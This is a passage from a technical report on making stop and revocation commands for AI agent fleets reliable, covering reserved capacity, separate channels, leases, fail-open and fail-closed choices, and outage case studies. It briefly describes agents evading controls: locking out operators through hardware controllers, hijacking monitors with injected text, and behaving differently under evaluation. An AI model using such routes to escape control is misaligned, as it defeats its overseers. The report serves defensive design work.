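Reserved capacity costs money and sits idle most of the time. If the operator takes one of the twenty gateways out of ordinary service, the other nineteen run at 84% of capacity instead of 80%, and the mean time for a check rises from 40 to 51 milliseconds. The agents' spare capacity falls from 500 requests a second to 375, so it would take 42 looping agents to overload the gateways, down from 56. The reserve makes an overload more likely but much easier to end. Adding a twenty-first gateway avoids this trade-off and raises gateway costs by about 5%.

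With group commands, the reserve can be much smaller. On the agents' machines it is small in any case, because a supervisor's resource use is low and fairly steady. Protecting 256 MB for a supervisor on a machine with 128 GB would take up 0.2% of the memory. By contrast, Zheng and colleagues estimate that a fixed limit set at the agents' own peak memory use would waste over 90% of the memory, since agents reach that peak less than 2% of the time.

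#### Everything labelled urgent

Once a fast path exists, teams have good reasons to use it for other work. A customer-facing agent's request may seem urgent, and so may a month-end billing job. If the path accepts both, they can fill it during an overload and leave no room for stop and revoke. The site where every user was a superuser had a similar problem.

The reserved path should accept only commands that reduce what agents can do, such as stop, revoke and lower a budget. It should refuse commands that start agents, issue ordinary grants or produce reports. The server should classify a command by its verified sender and its type, and ignore any priority the request claims, because otherwise an agent could mark its own requests as urgent. The few jobs that need a grant to finish safely can get it through the stop service, which can check that they were already running.

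With these rules, misuse can stop agents that should be running but can't give an agent new powers. Stopping agents wrongly can still do serious damage, especially if an automatic monitor can stop the whole fleet, because an attacker could hijack the monitor with injected text and shut down a company's agents. Each sender should have its own limit on how many agents it can stop, and a monitor for the refund agents should have no authority over other agents.

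#### Floods aimed at the reserve

An attacker who knows about the reserved path may flood it with forged commands. If the server takes 8 milliseconds to reject each one, the same time as an ordinary gateway check, 125 forgeries a second will fill the reserve. If it takes 50 microseconds, the attacker has to send 20,000 a second.

A server can reject forged commands quickly by checking them with keys it already holds in memory. A stop command can carry a short code computed from its contents and a secret key. The server recomputes the code and discards the command if the codes don't match, before it opens a database connection or contacts the login service. The check also works when the login service is down.

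However, a withdrawn operator key keeps working until the servers update their lists. This delay is more acceptable for stop commands than for ordinary grants, because a stolen key can only stop agents. Checks that take little computation also can't help if the flood fills the network connection in front of the server, which is one reason to use a separate network for these commands.

#### Repeated commands

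Genuine commands can flood the reserve too. Suppose the control panel sends 2,000 separate revocations and repeats any still unanswered after 5, 10 and 15 seconds. The server would finish the originals in 16 seconds, but by then another 2,250 duplicates would be waiting. A new stop command arriving then would wait 18 seconds behind them. The server can prevent this by merging each repeat with the copy already in the queue.

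Merging is safe only if repeating a command has no further effect. "Mark the refund agents as stopped" passes this test, while a button that switches between stopped and running doesn't, because a second press would restart the agents.

Epoch changes should also be safe to repeat. If an operator sends "raise the epoch by one" three times because the panel seems frozen, the epoch may go from 41 to 44. Each increase also cancels any grants issued since the previous one, including those for tools that are finishing a migration. The command "set the epoch to at least 42" has the same effect however many times it arrives, and a delayed copy changes nothing if the epoch is already 43.

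## Separate channels and shared dependencies

Reserved capacity on a server doesn't help if the stop command never reaches it. The command may be stuck behind data that agents have sent over the same connection, or the whole network may be down. Some protocols solve the first problem by letting urgent messages pass blocked data. A network outage requires another path, which may depend on the same login service or network addresses as the original.

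### Messages that pass blocked data

Most network connections have *flow control*, which makes the sender wait when the receiver's buffer is full. If a server is too busy to read the agents' data, a stop command on the same connection has to wait too, perhaps without leaving the operator's computer.

Users of Telnet, an early protocol for working on a remote computer, had this problem with runaway programs. At a directly connected terminal, they could press a special key to interrupt the program. Over a network, flow control could hold the signal back. Postel and Reynolds (1983), in *Telnet Protocol Specification*, describe a remedy called the Synch signal:

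1. The user's computer puts an "Interrupt Process" command in the data stream, followed by a marker.
2. It also sends an urgent notification, which flow control doesn't hold back.
3. On receiving the notification, the remote computer scans the waiting data and discards everything except commands.
4. It acts on the interrupt when it finds it, and resumes normal processing at the marker.

The interrupt still travels with the blocked data, and the notification makes the receiver discard the data ahead of it. In the earlier retry storm, each gateway replica has 10,500 requests waiting after a minute. If it could scan and discard each one in 50 microseconds, it would reach the stop command in about half a second instead of 84 seconds. But it would also discard requests from well-behaved agents.

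The network may merge several Synch signals into one, so the receiver can't count them. The 1983 specification lets a computer ignore the interrupt if it doesn't offer that function to its local users. A later standard, reproduced in Connected: An Internet Encyclopedia, requires servers to support the interrupt. The Synch uses the same connection as the blocked data and fails if that connection breaks, although Postel and Reynolds call it an out-of-band signal.

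HTTP/2, a common protocol for calls between services, carries many requests over one connection. IETF's *HTTP/2* (2022) gives each request its own stream, so one stalled request doesn't block the others. Flow control applies only to DATA frames, which carry the contents of requests and responses. The HEADERS frame that opens a request is exempt, so a short stop command sent in that frame can get through even when the agents' uploads have used up the flow-control allowance.

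This exemption has limits. A server may cap the number of simultaneous requests on a connection, and agents can reach that cap. The underlying TCP connection also has its own flow control and delivers data in order, so one lost packet delays everything behind it. Upgrading to HTTP/3 removes the exemption, because all HTTP/3 frames are subject to flow control. *Does HTTP spec mention all frames are flow controlled?* (2020), a comment on the draft standard, accepts this change but warns that it could surprise people who assume otherwise. A separate connection for stop commands avoids these problems in both versions.

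In Erlang, a language for systems with many small concurrent processes, each process has a message queue. A worker can choose to receive an order to terminate as a message, which lets it finish safely, but the message joins the back of the queue. *Priority Messages* (Green, 2025) proposed letting selected messages go ahead of ordinary ones, and *Erlang/OTP 28.0* (Nord, 2025) announced the feature that May. A worker must create a special address for priority messages and can give that address only to its supervisor, so other processes can't label their own messages urgent. Green rejected a design in which the worker would check every message for an urgent label, because this would add work to a process already falling behind.

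Priority changes only the message's place in the queue after it arrives. Erlang's *Processes* gives no limit on delivery time and warns that messages between machines can be lost if the connection fails. If the outgoing buffer fills, Erlang suspends the sender by default, and that sender could be the supervisor trying to stop the worker. Erlang also can't force certain code written in other languages to stop, even after marking the process as exiting.

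### Separate networks, accounts and credentials

All of these methods need a working connection and a running receiver. Operators can reduce sharing further by giving the stop path its own equipment and accounts.

| Separation | What it gives the operator | What it may still share |
|---|---|---|
| Management network | A path to each machine that agent traffic can't fill | Power, cable routes, DNS, login service |
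| Hardware management controller | A way to switch off a machine whose operating system has frozen | The server's network port; one password across all controllers |
| Separate cloud account | API quotas that the agents can't use up | The cloud provider's control plane |
| Separate identity provider | A login service that agents can't overload | DNS, certificates, the operator's laptop |
| Break-glass access | A way in when normal login fails | Whatever service checks the emergency credentials |

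A hardware management controller is a small computer inside a server, with its own processor and often its own network port. It can cut the server's power even when the main processor has stopped responding. This abruptly ends every program on the machine, so it is better suited to stopping a runaway agent than to interrupting a half-finished migration. Customers who rent cloud machines usually can't reach the controller and have to rely on the provider's API. On many servers, a program with administrator rights can change the controller's settings from inside the machine, so an agent with those rights might lock the operator out.

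A separate cloud account needs advance permission to revoke identities and shut down machines in the agents' account, and the agents must not be able to remove that permission. The separate account doesn't help if the provider's management service is down, since both accounts depend on it.

Break-glass credentials should work without the normal login service. For example, an operator could keep a hardware key in a safe, and the stop server could check its signature without contacting another service. Each use should alert other staff and leave a record that the operator can't erase. The key should permit only stopping and revoking, with a different credential for repairs and restarts.

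### The nuclear rule on sharing

In a nuclear plant, a control system adjusts the reactor during normal operation, and a protection system shuts it down in an emergency. Despite its name, the control system corresponds to an agent system's data plane, and the protection system corresponds to its stop service.

Both nuclear systems need measurements such as temperature and pressure, so separating them completely would require two sets of sensors. Criterion 24 of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) design rules instead specifies how much the two systems can share. According to the NRC, its predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, issued the rules in 1971.

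Under Criterion 24, the protection system must still meet all its requirements for reliability, redundancy and independence after either of these events:

- any single component or channel of the control system fails;
- any single protection component or channel that both systems use fails, or someone takes it out of service.

The word "redundancy" makes this rule strict. Criterion 21 requires that no single failure disable protection, so the system that remains after a shared part fails must be able to survive another failure. Suppose any one of several sensor channels can trigger a shutdown. If there are two channels and one is shared with the control system, losing the shared channel leaves only one, with no backup, which breaks the rule. A design with three channels, one of them shared, meets the rule because two would remain.

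A shared part needs this extra margin because its failure can both cause an emergency and weaken the response to it. If a shared sensor reads too low, the control system may raise the reactor's power while the protection system receives the same false reading.

An operator faces a similar risk if stopping runaway agents requires a login service that those agents can overload. Suppose the operator can stop them through a control panel that needs this login or an emergency route that doesn't. If the login service fails, only the emergency route remains. To meet Criterion 24, the operator would need a third route or a separate login for the panel.

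Criterion 24 also requires connections between the two systems to be limited so that they don't significantly impair safety. This part is much less precise, so the designer and regulator have to judge each connection.

Two copies of the same equipment can fail for the same reason, so another NRC rule requires certain reactors to have a second shutdown system that works differently from the first. The rule, quoted in NRC's *Acceptance Criteria and Guidelines for Instrumentation and Control Systems Important to Safety* (1997), requires the second system to be independent at every step, from the sensor's output to the point where power to the control rods is cut. For agents, the equivalent independence would run from the alert to the moment the last process stops. Two control panels that both call the same Kubernetes API server wouldn't qualify.

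Few agent systems need this much separation. Even for nuclear sites, NRC guidance assumes that most facilities that don't generate power can keep risk acceptably small without separating the protection system from other subsystems. Engineers can also integrate safety systems with other systems in factories, but if one system can't survive the complete failure of the other, they must manage the whole combination to the safety system's standard, according to the trade magazine Control Global. For an agent operator, that would mean reviewing every change to a shared harness as carefully as a change to the stop service.

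### Finding hidden dependencies

An operator can look for sharing before an emergency with a fairly simple procedure:

1. Write down every step between the alert and the end of the last agent process, including what people have to do.
2. List what each step needs, then what those things need, until the list stops growing.
3. Remove one item at a time and check whether any route can still stop the agents.
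4. If removing an item blocks every route, add a route that works without it.

Here is part of the result for the control panel in the earlier example.

| Item removed | What fails | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| DNS | The browser can't find the panel | Keep the numerical addresses offline |
| Login service | The operator can't enter the panel | Emergency credentials that the stop server checks itself |
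| Valid certificate | The browser or gateway refuses the connection | An emergency route with a different issuer and expiry date |
| Company network | The laptop can't reach the panel | A mobile connection to the management network |
| Operator's laptop | Nobody can send the command | A second device, stored separately |
| Chat and online documents | Staff can't find each other or the instructions | A printed procedure with phone numbers |

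A shared laptop can be a security risk even when it works. Control Global quotes Goble, whose firm tests industrial safety systems, as saying that his engineers typically needed half an hour to an hour to break in and shut down the safety system. It made little difference whether the safety system was integrated with the control system or only connected to it. He blames the engineering workstations, which give an attacker access to both systems. An agent that runs on an operator's laptop could exploit the same weakness if the laptop also holds the emergency credentials.

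Removing an item on paper is easy, but a real test can reveal dependencies missing from the list. The test must last until cached addresses expire, and the operator must start it logged out, because an old session may hide the need for a login service.

Even one shared dependency can cancel most of the benefit of a second route. If each of two routes is unavailable 1% of the time for independent reasons, both are unavailable at once 0.01% of the time. If both also need a login service that is down 0.5% of the time, that rises to about 0.51%, roughly fifty times as much.

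### Facebook, 4 October 2021

The day after its outage, Facebook (2021) explained that a command issued during routine maintenance had disconnected its data centres from one another. The command was meant to check the capacity of the *backbone*, the network between the data centres. A tool should have blocked the command but had a bug.

Facebook's DNS servers, which other computers use to find its services, were designed to withdraw from the internet if they couldn't reach the data centres. All of them did so at once, so nobody could reach them even though they were still running. Cloudflare's *Understanding how Facebook disappeared from the Internet* describes the DNS failure as the first symptom visible from outside, although the problem had started in the backbone.

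The same failure blocked the repair. Engineers couldn't reach the data centres over the normal network, and many of their diagnostic tools needed DNS. The out-of-band network was down too, so Facebook sent people to the buildings. Physical security slowed them down, and the equipment was hard to modify even with physical access.

Facebook doesn't explain why its out-of-band network failed. In *FB Outage AAR I*, a post to a mailing list for network engineers, Metz (2021) guessed that staff didn't have the addresses of the out-of-band equipment and expected DNS to supply them. If so, this is a good example of a hidden shared dependency, but nobody at Facebook confirmed the guess.

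Power use at individual data centres had dropped by tens of megawatts, so bringing everything back at once could have damaged equipment or overloaded caches. Facebook credits the smooth restart to its regular drills, in which it takes a service or a whole region offline, although none of them had simulated the loss of the whole backbone.

### Cloudflare, 18 November 2025

Cloudflare runs a network that protects and speeds up other companies' websites. *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025) traces the outage to a change in database permissions, which doubled the size of a file used for detecting bots. The file exceeded a fixed limit in the software that handles customers' traffic, causing it to crash across the network.

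The control panel was mostly working, but most customers couldn't log in. Its login page used Turnstile, Cloudflare's own test for telling people from bots, and Turnstile had failed with the rest of the network. Customers who were already logged in could keep using it. The panel had problems from 11:30 to 13:10 UTC. It had problems again from 14:40 to 15:30, after engineers had restored the correct file, because a backlog of login attempts and retries overwhelmed it.

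Cloudflare also sells a login service, Access, that companies put in front of their own applications. During the outage, new logins to Access failed for most users until 13:05, but existing sessions continued. Changes to its settings either failed or spread very slowly. An agent that was already logged in could have kept working while a customer's attempt to revoke its access failed.

Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) reports that in this outage and a shorter one on 5 December, the company's security systems kept its own staff from the tools they needed for repairs, and some internal systems depended on the services that had failed. Cloudflare protects its infrastructure with its own products, so a failure of those products can lock out the people who have to fix them.

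Before these outages, only a handful of people had break-glass access, and it covered few tools. By spring 2026, Cloudflare had added backup authorisation routes for 18 key services, along with emergency scripts and proxies. More than 200 staff took part in a drill on 7 April 2026. Cloudflare gives no figures for how long staff took to gain access or how many attempts failed.

### OpenAI, 9 July 2025

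According to OpenAI's *High error rates in gpt-4.1-mini API and ChatGPT Search* (2025), a separate control cluster that mainly managed low-priority work was also managing some production models. A faulty code change in that cluster reduced the success rate of requests to one model for about 20 minutes and caused many more errors in ChatGPT's search for about 35 minutes.

The engineers could still reach the cluster and quickly reversed the change, so this outage didn't block repair as the other two did. But it shows that a separation in a system's design can be incomplete in practice. An operator who trusted the cluster's intended purpose might have tested a risky change there, or switched it off in an emergency, without expecting to affect customers.

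OpenAI added safeguards to keep production models off the cluster and began moving those already there to the production control cluster. Operators of agent systems can check for the same problem by comparing what each control cluster is supposed to manage with what it currently manages. They have to repeat the comparison because a later change can reintroduce the sharing.

### What a second path costs

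Every separate path adds software to update and accounts to manage. With a second identity provider, for example, a company has to remove departing employees from two systems, and a missed account could leave a former employee with emergency access. A management network also connects machines that the company may have isolated from one another. An attacker who gets onto the network may be able to switch off or take over all of them.

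How long an unused path stays broken depends on how often staff test it. Suppose an emergency path breaks at random once every two years on average, and staff repair it only when a test reveals the fault. It would be broken about 21% of the time with yearly tests and about 2% of the time with monthly tests. Routine stop commands can also serve as tests, as long as ordinary work doesn't come to depend on the path.

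Emergency credentials also attract attackers, who have more chances to steal one when more people hold them. If each credential independently has a 0.1% chance of being stolen in a year, the chance that at least one is stolen is about 0.5% with five credentials and 18% with 200. Having too few credentials can be just as dangerous if everyone who holds one is asleep or can't be reached.

Facebook considered its strong security worth the slower recovery, because the security protects the company every day and such outages should be rare. Cloudflare chose to give more people emergency access. An agent operator can make the credential for stopping agents easy to reach and protect the credential for repairs more heavily. Each stop credential, like each automatic monitor, should cover only a limited group of agents, and restarting them can wait for a second person's approval.

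## What happens when the control plane fails

Extra paths make a gateway less likely to lose contact with the control plane, but it can still happen. A gateway that gets no answer can't detect whether the control plane has crashed or has just revoked the grant that a waiting request relies on. It must either refuse the request (fail closed) or allow it (fail open).

Suppose the gateways in the example fleet can't reach the control plane 0.1% of the time, or about nine hours a year. If they fail closed, the 2,000 agents lose about 63 million checked actions a year, nearly all of them legitimate. If they fail open, the work continues, but so does any agent that the operator tries to revoke during the outage. The agents may even cause the outage by overloading the service that answers the gateways' checks, and gateways that fail open will then approve whatever the agents request next.

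If agents fail closed, an attacker who can overload the control plane can halt the whole fleet. But where agents can move money or delete data, a halt is usually easier to recover from than hours of unchecked actions.

Refusals can also mislead people about the cause. In April 2026, timeouts made OpenAI's API reject some requests with authentication errors for about 36 hours, according to a machine-written summary in IsDown's *Elevated 401 errors for API endpoints* (2026). In *Elevated errors for OpenAI Assistants-based agents* (2026), Runbear asked affected customers not to replace their API keys or change permissions. A gateway that fails closed should return different errors for "revoked" and "unable to check", so operators don't spend the outage replacing valid credentials.

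### Certificate checks in browsers

Web browsers have faced the same choice for years. A website proves its identity with a certificate, which ties its name to a cryptographic key. If someone steals the key, the issuing certificate authority can revoke the certificate. Browsers can check for this online using the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP). In *No, don't enable revocation checking* (ImperialViolet, 2014), Adam Langley, who worked on Google's Chrome, defines *hard-fail* as rejecting a certificate when no answer arrives and *soft-fail* as accepting it.

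Langley reports that everyone used soft-fail, for several reasons. OCSP servers were sometimes unreachable. Hotel Wi-Fi networks often showed a login page that needed a certificate, while blocking the server that could confirm it. Hard-fail would also have let an attacker take down many websites by flooding one OCSP service. Cloudflare's *High-reliability OCSP stapling and why it matters* likewise says that with hard-fail "an OCSP outage would be an Internet outage".

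Soft-fail offers little protection against a stolen key, because an attacker must intercept the victim's traffic to exploit the key and can usually block the OCSP check too. Langley compares soft-fail to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash" in *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (ImperialViolet, 2012). Even an attacker who can't block the check may be able to replay a signed "valid" answer from before the revocation, since these answers last for days.

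Kirk Hall disputed this argument in CA/Browser Forum's *Certificate lifetimes* (2017), a mailing-list discussion, saying that if 90% of checks got an answer, users would be much safer than with no checks. That is true when checks fail at random, but an attacker who can block them chooses which ones fail. The 2014 ImperialViolet post allows an exception for signed programs sent by email, where a soft-fail check still helps because an attacker may be able to email someone a bad program without controlling that person's network.

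An agent's revocation check is like the email case if agents can't affect the path to the control plane, and like the browser case if they can. Failing open is therefore much more dangerous when the control plane shares servers or networks with the agents.

GRC's *Why hasn't revocation been fixed?* reports using hard-fail in Firefox without a single problem. But that is one organisation's experience, and attackers have little reason to flood OCSP servers while few people use hard-fail. Another proposal, Must-Staple, required a website to supply a recent OCSP answer with its certificate. According to Helme, it never became popular, because a site's availability would have depended on a server its owner didn't control.

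Let's Encrypt, a large certificate authority, shut down its OCSP service on 6 August 2025. *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life* (Aas, 2025) gives privacy as the main reason, since each revocation check revealed to the authority which site someone was visiting. The service also took a lot of resources to run, with a peak of about 340 billion requests a month. Let's Encrypt now publishes lists of revoked certificates instead.

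Let's Encrypt also issues certificates that expire after 160 hours, though most of its certificates still last 90 days. McPherrin (2026), in *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available*, presents the shorter certificates as a way to rely less on unreliable revocation. They work much like leases. According to Let's Encrypt's *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans*, industry rules will cap certificate lifetimes at 47 days from March 2029.

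### Lease arithmetic

A lease is permission that expires unless the control plane renews it, so an agent can keep working through a short outage but stops during a longer one. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) proposed the method for keeping cached copies of files consistent. In that design, crashes and lost messages can slow the system but can't make it use outdated data. The guarantee doesn't cover components that misbehave, so the enforcement point, rather than the agent, has to check the lease.

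Suppose each agent has a 60-second lease and renews it every 20 seconds. When a renewal is due, the lease has 40 seconds left, so an agent that retries quickly after a failure keeps its lease through any control-plane outage shorter than 40 seconds. If it instead waits 20 seconds after each failed attempt, the third attempt comes just as the lease expires, and the agent is sure to keep its lease only through outages shorter than 20 seconds.

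If renewals fail, the enforcement point starts refusing the agent's requests 60 seconds after the last successful renewal, plus any clock error. An operator can also stop an agent by refusing to renew its lease. If the stop order arrives at a random moment between renewals, the agent keeps its permission for another 50 seconds on average.

*Leases* assumes that machines' clocks nearly agree. If a grant carries a fixed expiry time and the gateway's clock is two seconds slow, the agent gets two extra seconds. A gateway can avoid this by timing the 60 seconds itself, but it should start when it sends the renewal request. If it starts when the reply arrives, a reply that takes 20 seconds to cross an overloaded network could extend the lease by nearly 20 seconds.

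In general, an agent with lease length T and renewal interval R keeps running through outages shorter than T − R and stops within T of its last renewal. The table assumes that agents renew after a third of the lease and retry quickly.

| Lease | Outage survived | Longest run after last renewal | Renewals a second, 2,000 agents | Most actions by an agent looping at 10 a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
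| 15 seconds | 10 seconds | 15 seconds | 400 | 150 |
| 60 seconds | 40 seconds | 60 seconds | 100 | 600 |
| 10 minutes | 6 min 40 s | 10 minutes | 10 | 6,000 |
| 4 hours | 2 h 40 min | 4 hours | 0.4 | 144,000 |

For the refund agent that pays out €500 a second, the 60-second lease limits the loss to €30,000 and the 4-hour lease to €7.2 million. Renewing more often helps only slightly, because a lease always expires during an outage longer than its term. An operator who wants agents to keep working during a two-hour outage has to accept that a revoked agent might keep working too.

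If leases last 10 minutes and gateways check the revocation epoch every 5 seconds, the operator can revoke an agent in about 5 seconds when the control plane is healthy. During an outage, revocation can take up to 10 minutes.

### Continuing on the last known state

A gateway can also keep a copy of the current rules and revocations and continue enforcing it during an outage, which engineers call *static stability*. Unlike a gateway that allows everything, it still blocks any agent whose revocation reached it before the outage, and misses only later orders.

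Browsers provide some evidence for this approach. Netcraft's *Certificate revocation* explains that revocation lists a browser has already downloaded still protect it on a hostile network, where an attacker could block a live check. Chrome began receiving lists of important revocations through its update system. ImperialViolet points out that an attacker has to block updates continuously from the moment of revocation to keep a revocation off that list, but has to block an online check only during the attack.

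This advantage is smaller with runaway agents, because the overload often comes before the stop order. Looping agents may already have cut the gateways off from the control plane by the time the operator tries to revoke their grants, so the gateways' last known state still lists those grants as valid. The reserved capacity for polling described earlier matters most in this case.

The copy also needs an age limit, after which the gateway refuses requests. The Sovereign Execution Broker, for instance, refused everything once its stored epoch was more than 5 seconds old. Gateways should report the age of their copies, because a fleet that keeps working can hide a control-plane failure, as cached addresses did in OpenAI's 2024 outage. They should also save their copies to disk. Otherwise, a gateway that restarts while the control plane is down will have an empty list of revocations, and will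 have to refuse everyone or let revoked agents back in.

### OpenAI and AWS on brief outages

OpenAI and AWS give nearly opposite advice about outages. OpenAI's Control Room fails closed, halting research when its central service is down. Raj reports that OpenAI designed the service to keep operating when other systems fail, which should make these halts rarer.

AWS's *AGENTREL04-BP04 Implement resilient control planes for agent coordination* tells operators to let agents finish work they have already started during a brief control-plane outage. It lists tying agents too closely to the control plane as a common mistake and rates the risk of ignoring this guidance as high.

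Part of the disagreement is about terms. AWS is mainly concerned with the software that assigns tasks and records their progress, which this report places in the data plane. An agent could safely finish a task after losing contact with its orchestrator, as long as a gateway could still check its grants. But AWS also advises against any design that needs constant contact with the control plane, which would include one that makes a fresh authorisation check on every request.

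The two companies are also protecting different things. A halt in OpenAI's research wastes time and computing power, but the models under test may be trying to get around their controls. AWS is advising businesses whose customers may be waiting for an order or a payment. Neither company gives measurements of how much work would be lost in an outage or how many harmful actions would get through.

AWS doesn't specify how long a "brief" outage is, and a lease would force an operator to choose a number. Control Room's engines store authorisations for a short time, so jobs may already survive an outage of a few seconds, but OpenAI hasn't published whether the engines keep using stored authorisations when the service is unavailable. If they do, the practical disagreement would be about whether agents can work alone for seconds or for minutes.

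### A rule by type of action

One possible compromise is to let agents keep reading during an outage but delay irreversible changes until it ends. The refund agent could still look up orders and draft replies, but its refunds would stay on hold. The rule needs several exceptions when applied to other actions.

| Action | During the outage | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read an order | Continue, up to a local rate limit | It changes nothing, but a loop still adds load |
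| Fetch an outside web page | Wait | The address can carry confidential data out |
| Draft an email without sending it | Continue until the lease expires | Someone can delete the draft |
| Issue a refund or delete a record | Wait | The operator may be unable to undo it |
| Finish a database migration | Continue to a safe point, with a deadline | Stopping halfway may do more damage |
| Restart a failed service | Ask a person with break-glass access | Waiting and acting can both do harm |

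The rate limit on reads is essential because, if looping agents caused the outage by reading orders, letting every read continue would sustain the overload. The limit doesn't cap the cost of the model calls between reads, so the agents' budgets must also keep working locally.

The gateway has to sort each action into classes that a person has defined in advance. Many changes are only partly reversible. An agent might be able to reverse each price change it makes in a shop, but not the sales that customers complete at the wrong price.

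Some products can disable write actions separately from other actions. In April 2026, a fault automatically disabled write actions for some of ChatGPT's connections to workplace software. IsDown's *Partial Disruption of ChatGPT Workspace Connector Write Actions* (2026) reproduces OpenAI's advice that administrators could turn them back on by hand. A manual override like this is useful after a false alarm, but during a real control-plane outage, an administrator under pressure might use it to restore access that someone else was trying to revoke.

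The rule fits AWS's guidance fairly well, since most tasks already under way could make some progress and a migration could reach a safe point. It wouldn't work inside Control Room, because an inference engine generates text before anyone knows what action will follow, so it can't let reads through while holding back deletions. OpenAI would need to apply the rule at a tool gateway, but then the model could keep running and looking for an unguarded path. For research on models that may do this, refusing all inference seems safer.

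### Google Cloud, 12 June 2025

The outage that led Google to choose failing open began in Service Control, the program that checks policies and quotas for requests to Google's APIs. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) reproduces the full incident report. On 29 May, Google had added a new quota check to the program. The region-by-region release didn't reveal the fault because the faulty code ran only when a particular kind of policy arrived.

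At about 10:45 am Pacific time on 12 June, someone added a policy with blank fields. The databases copied it around the world within seconds. In each region, Service Control read the blank fields, crashed, restarted and crashed again. Customers' API requests then failed with 503 (service unavailable) errors. Google hadn't designed this check to fail closed, but the crash had much the same effect.

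Google engineers began work within two minutes and found the cause within ten. The new code had a "red button" that could turn off the faulty check. The button was ready to deploy after about 25 minutes, and Google finished deploying it within 40. The outage therefore lasted much longer than the diagnosis, even with a built-in off switch.

Smaller regions recovered first. In us-central1, one of the larger regions, so many copies of Service Control restarted at once that they overloaded the database they shared. Engineers had to slow the restarts and send some traffic to other databases. Full recovery there took up to about 2 hours and 40 minutes. Google's first short report, copied in TrustLayer's *Google Cloud Major Outage* (2025), says every region except us-central1 had recovered by 12:48 and the incident ended at 13:49.

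The outage also disabled Google's public status page, which delayed its first notice by about an hour. Some customers' monitoring systems ran on Google Cloud and failed as well, so those customers couldn't see what was happening to their own services.

Google decided to divide Service Control into separate parts that fail open, so that it could still serve requests when one check failed. Failing open is sensible for a quota check, where the likely result is some extra use. But Service Control also helps confirm that requests are authorised, and Google didn't specify which checks would fail open. An operator who made revocation checks fail open would give revoked agents their access back during an outage.

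Google also promised to distribute policy data gradually, with time to detect errors, but revocations can't wait for a gradual rollout. An operator can introduce new rules in stages but send revocations everywhere at once, in a fixed format that each gateway can check completely. A gateway that receives a malformed update should reject it and keep the last valid version. If Service Control had handled the blank fields this way, it probably wouldn't have crashed.

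A faulty control plane may also keep running but return wrong results, and then neither failing closed nor failing open applies. In October 2025, a fault lasting about 21 hours affected features that depended on role-based permissions in ChatGPT's business and education workspaces. According to an OpenAI notice reproduced in IsDown's *Codex, Connectors, Search, Agent, Deep Research, Custom GPTs, Project Sharing, ChatGPT Record* (2025), some features disappeared while others were "unexpectedly enabled even when toggled off".

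### Restarting safely

When a control plane returns after a long outage, the agents' leases have expired and all 2,000 need new ones. If they all request them in the same second, they could overload the control plane again. The usual remedy, which Service Control lacked, is *randomised exponential backoff*. After each failed attempt, the software doubles the range of possible waiting times and waits for a random time within it.

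The random choice matters as much as the doubling, because agents that all wait exactly 1, 2, 4 and then 8 seconds return together each time. Spreading 2,000 requests evenly over a minute reduces the load to about 33 a second. Later renewals also need some randomness, because agents that renew exactly every 20 seconds would keep arriving in the same bursts. Each agent could instead choose a new random interval between 15 and 20 seconds and still survive a 40-second outage.

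The operator should also readmit agents in stages, starting with perhaps 100 and doubling the number when error rates and waiting times look normal. Five doublings bring back the whole fleet. Google restored its cloud services in a similar way after a UK data centre lost power in October 2026. Google Cloud (2026) reports that power returned to the data halls at 08:20 local time. Engineers then checked that the storage systems were intact, and began gradually readmitting traffic at 11:45. Google did this to prevent data loss, although it lengthened the outage for some customers.

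Changes held back during the outage need the same care. If 1% of the example fleet's actions are refunds or deletions, a 40-minute outage leaves 48,000 of them waiting. The gateway should remove duplicates, discard requests that are too old, check the rest against current grants and budgets, and slowly release those that pass.

#### Keeping stopped agents stopped

Automatic recovery can restart work that an operator meant to end. AWS recommends that the orchestrator reassign an agent's task when the agent's regular signals, called heartbeats, stop arriving. The orchestrator may then give a stopped agent's harmful task to a new agent if it doesn't first check for a stop order.

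In Google's 2026 outage, cluster managers began rescheduling jobs 20 minutes after power returned to the data halls. Jobs in Dataflow, Google's data-processing service, did not respond to users' cancellation requests until the affected zone came back. Automatic recovery was useful for most customers, but a similar system for agents would have to apply any pending stop orders before resuming their work.

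The stop record should therefore cover the task as well as the agent, and every program that can start work should check it. The record also needs to distinguish an expired lease from a stop order. An agent that stopped only because the control plane was down can request a new lease automatically, but one that someone stopped should stay stopped until an authorised person releases it.

Restoring the control plane from a backup can erase a stop order. Suppose an operator stops the refund agents at noon and raises their epoch from 41 to 42. The database then fails, and engineers restore a copy from 11:30. The stop order disappears, the epoch goes back to 41, and any old grants that haven't expired become valid again. Before readmitting any agents, engineers should set the epoch higher than any value a gateway has seen. They then have to recover missing stop orders from the gateways' saved copies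 or a separate log. If they can't, they should treat every agent as stopped until someone reviews it.

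## Testing and requiring a working stop

Reserved capacity, separate channels and leases should make a stop more reliable, but an operator can't tell from a design whether a command will get through. A test may not reveal a problem either. OpenAI's staging test found none the day before its 2024 outage. An operator relying on a stop command has to test it under the conditions most likely to block it, and decide beforehand which results would count as failure.

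### A test that the design can fail

The test checks whether agent traffic affects the stop. If it doesn't, stop latency should be about the same whether the system is quiet or overloaded. If latency rises when the tester fills up one resource, the stop depends on that resource, even if the design documents show otherwise.

The control panel in the earlier example shares nine resources with the agents, from the login service to the memory on each agent's machine. A full test would go through them in turn:

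1. Build a copy of the system at full size, with dummy payment systems and mail servers. A smaller copy can miss faults that grow with the fleet.
2. Write down the pass limits, for example that 99.9% of stops finish within 30 seconds.
3. Saturate one shared resource with agent traffic and keep it saturated for five minutes. Queues grow throughout an overload, so a ten-second burst would make the stop look better than it is.
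4. Issue a stop or a revocation for one agent, a group or the whole fleet.
5. Record the results, let the system recover and move on to the next combination.

Nine resources, two commands and three target sizes make 54 combinations to test. Real overloads often affect several resources at once, and testing every pair of resources would add 216 more.

The test fleet should include a simple program that ignores every stop message, tries any credential it can find and starts copies of itself. A cooperative model is a poor substitute because it may stop when told to in a test but not in deployment. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its co-authors warn that agents may change their behaviour during an evaluation.

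| Measure | How to record it |
|---|---|
| Stop latency (median, 99th and 99.9th percentiles, maximum) | Time from the operator's first action to the last entry in any target's log |
| Actions completed after the command | Count them in the targets' logs, because a gateway's log omits whatever bypassed it |
| Surviving sub-agents and jobs | Compare what is still running with a list of everything the test started |
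| Unmediated paths (routes with no enforcement point) | Look for actions in the targets' logs that no gateway approved |
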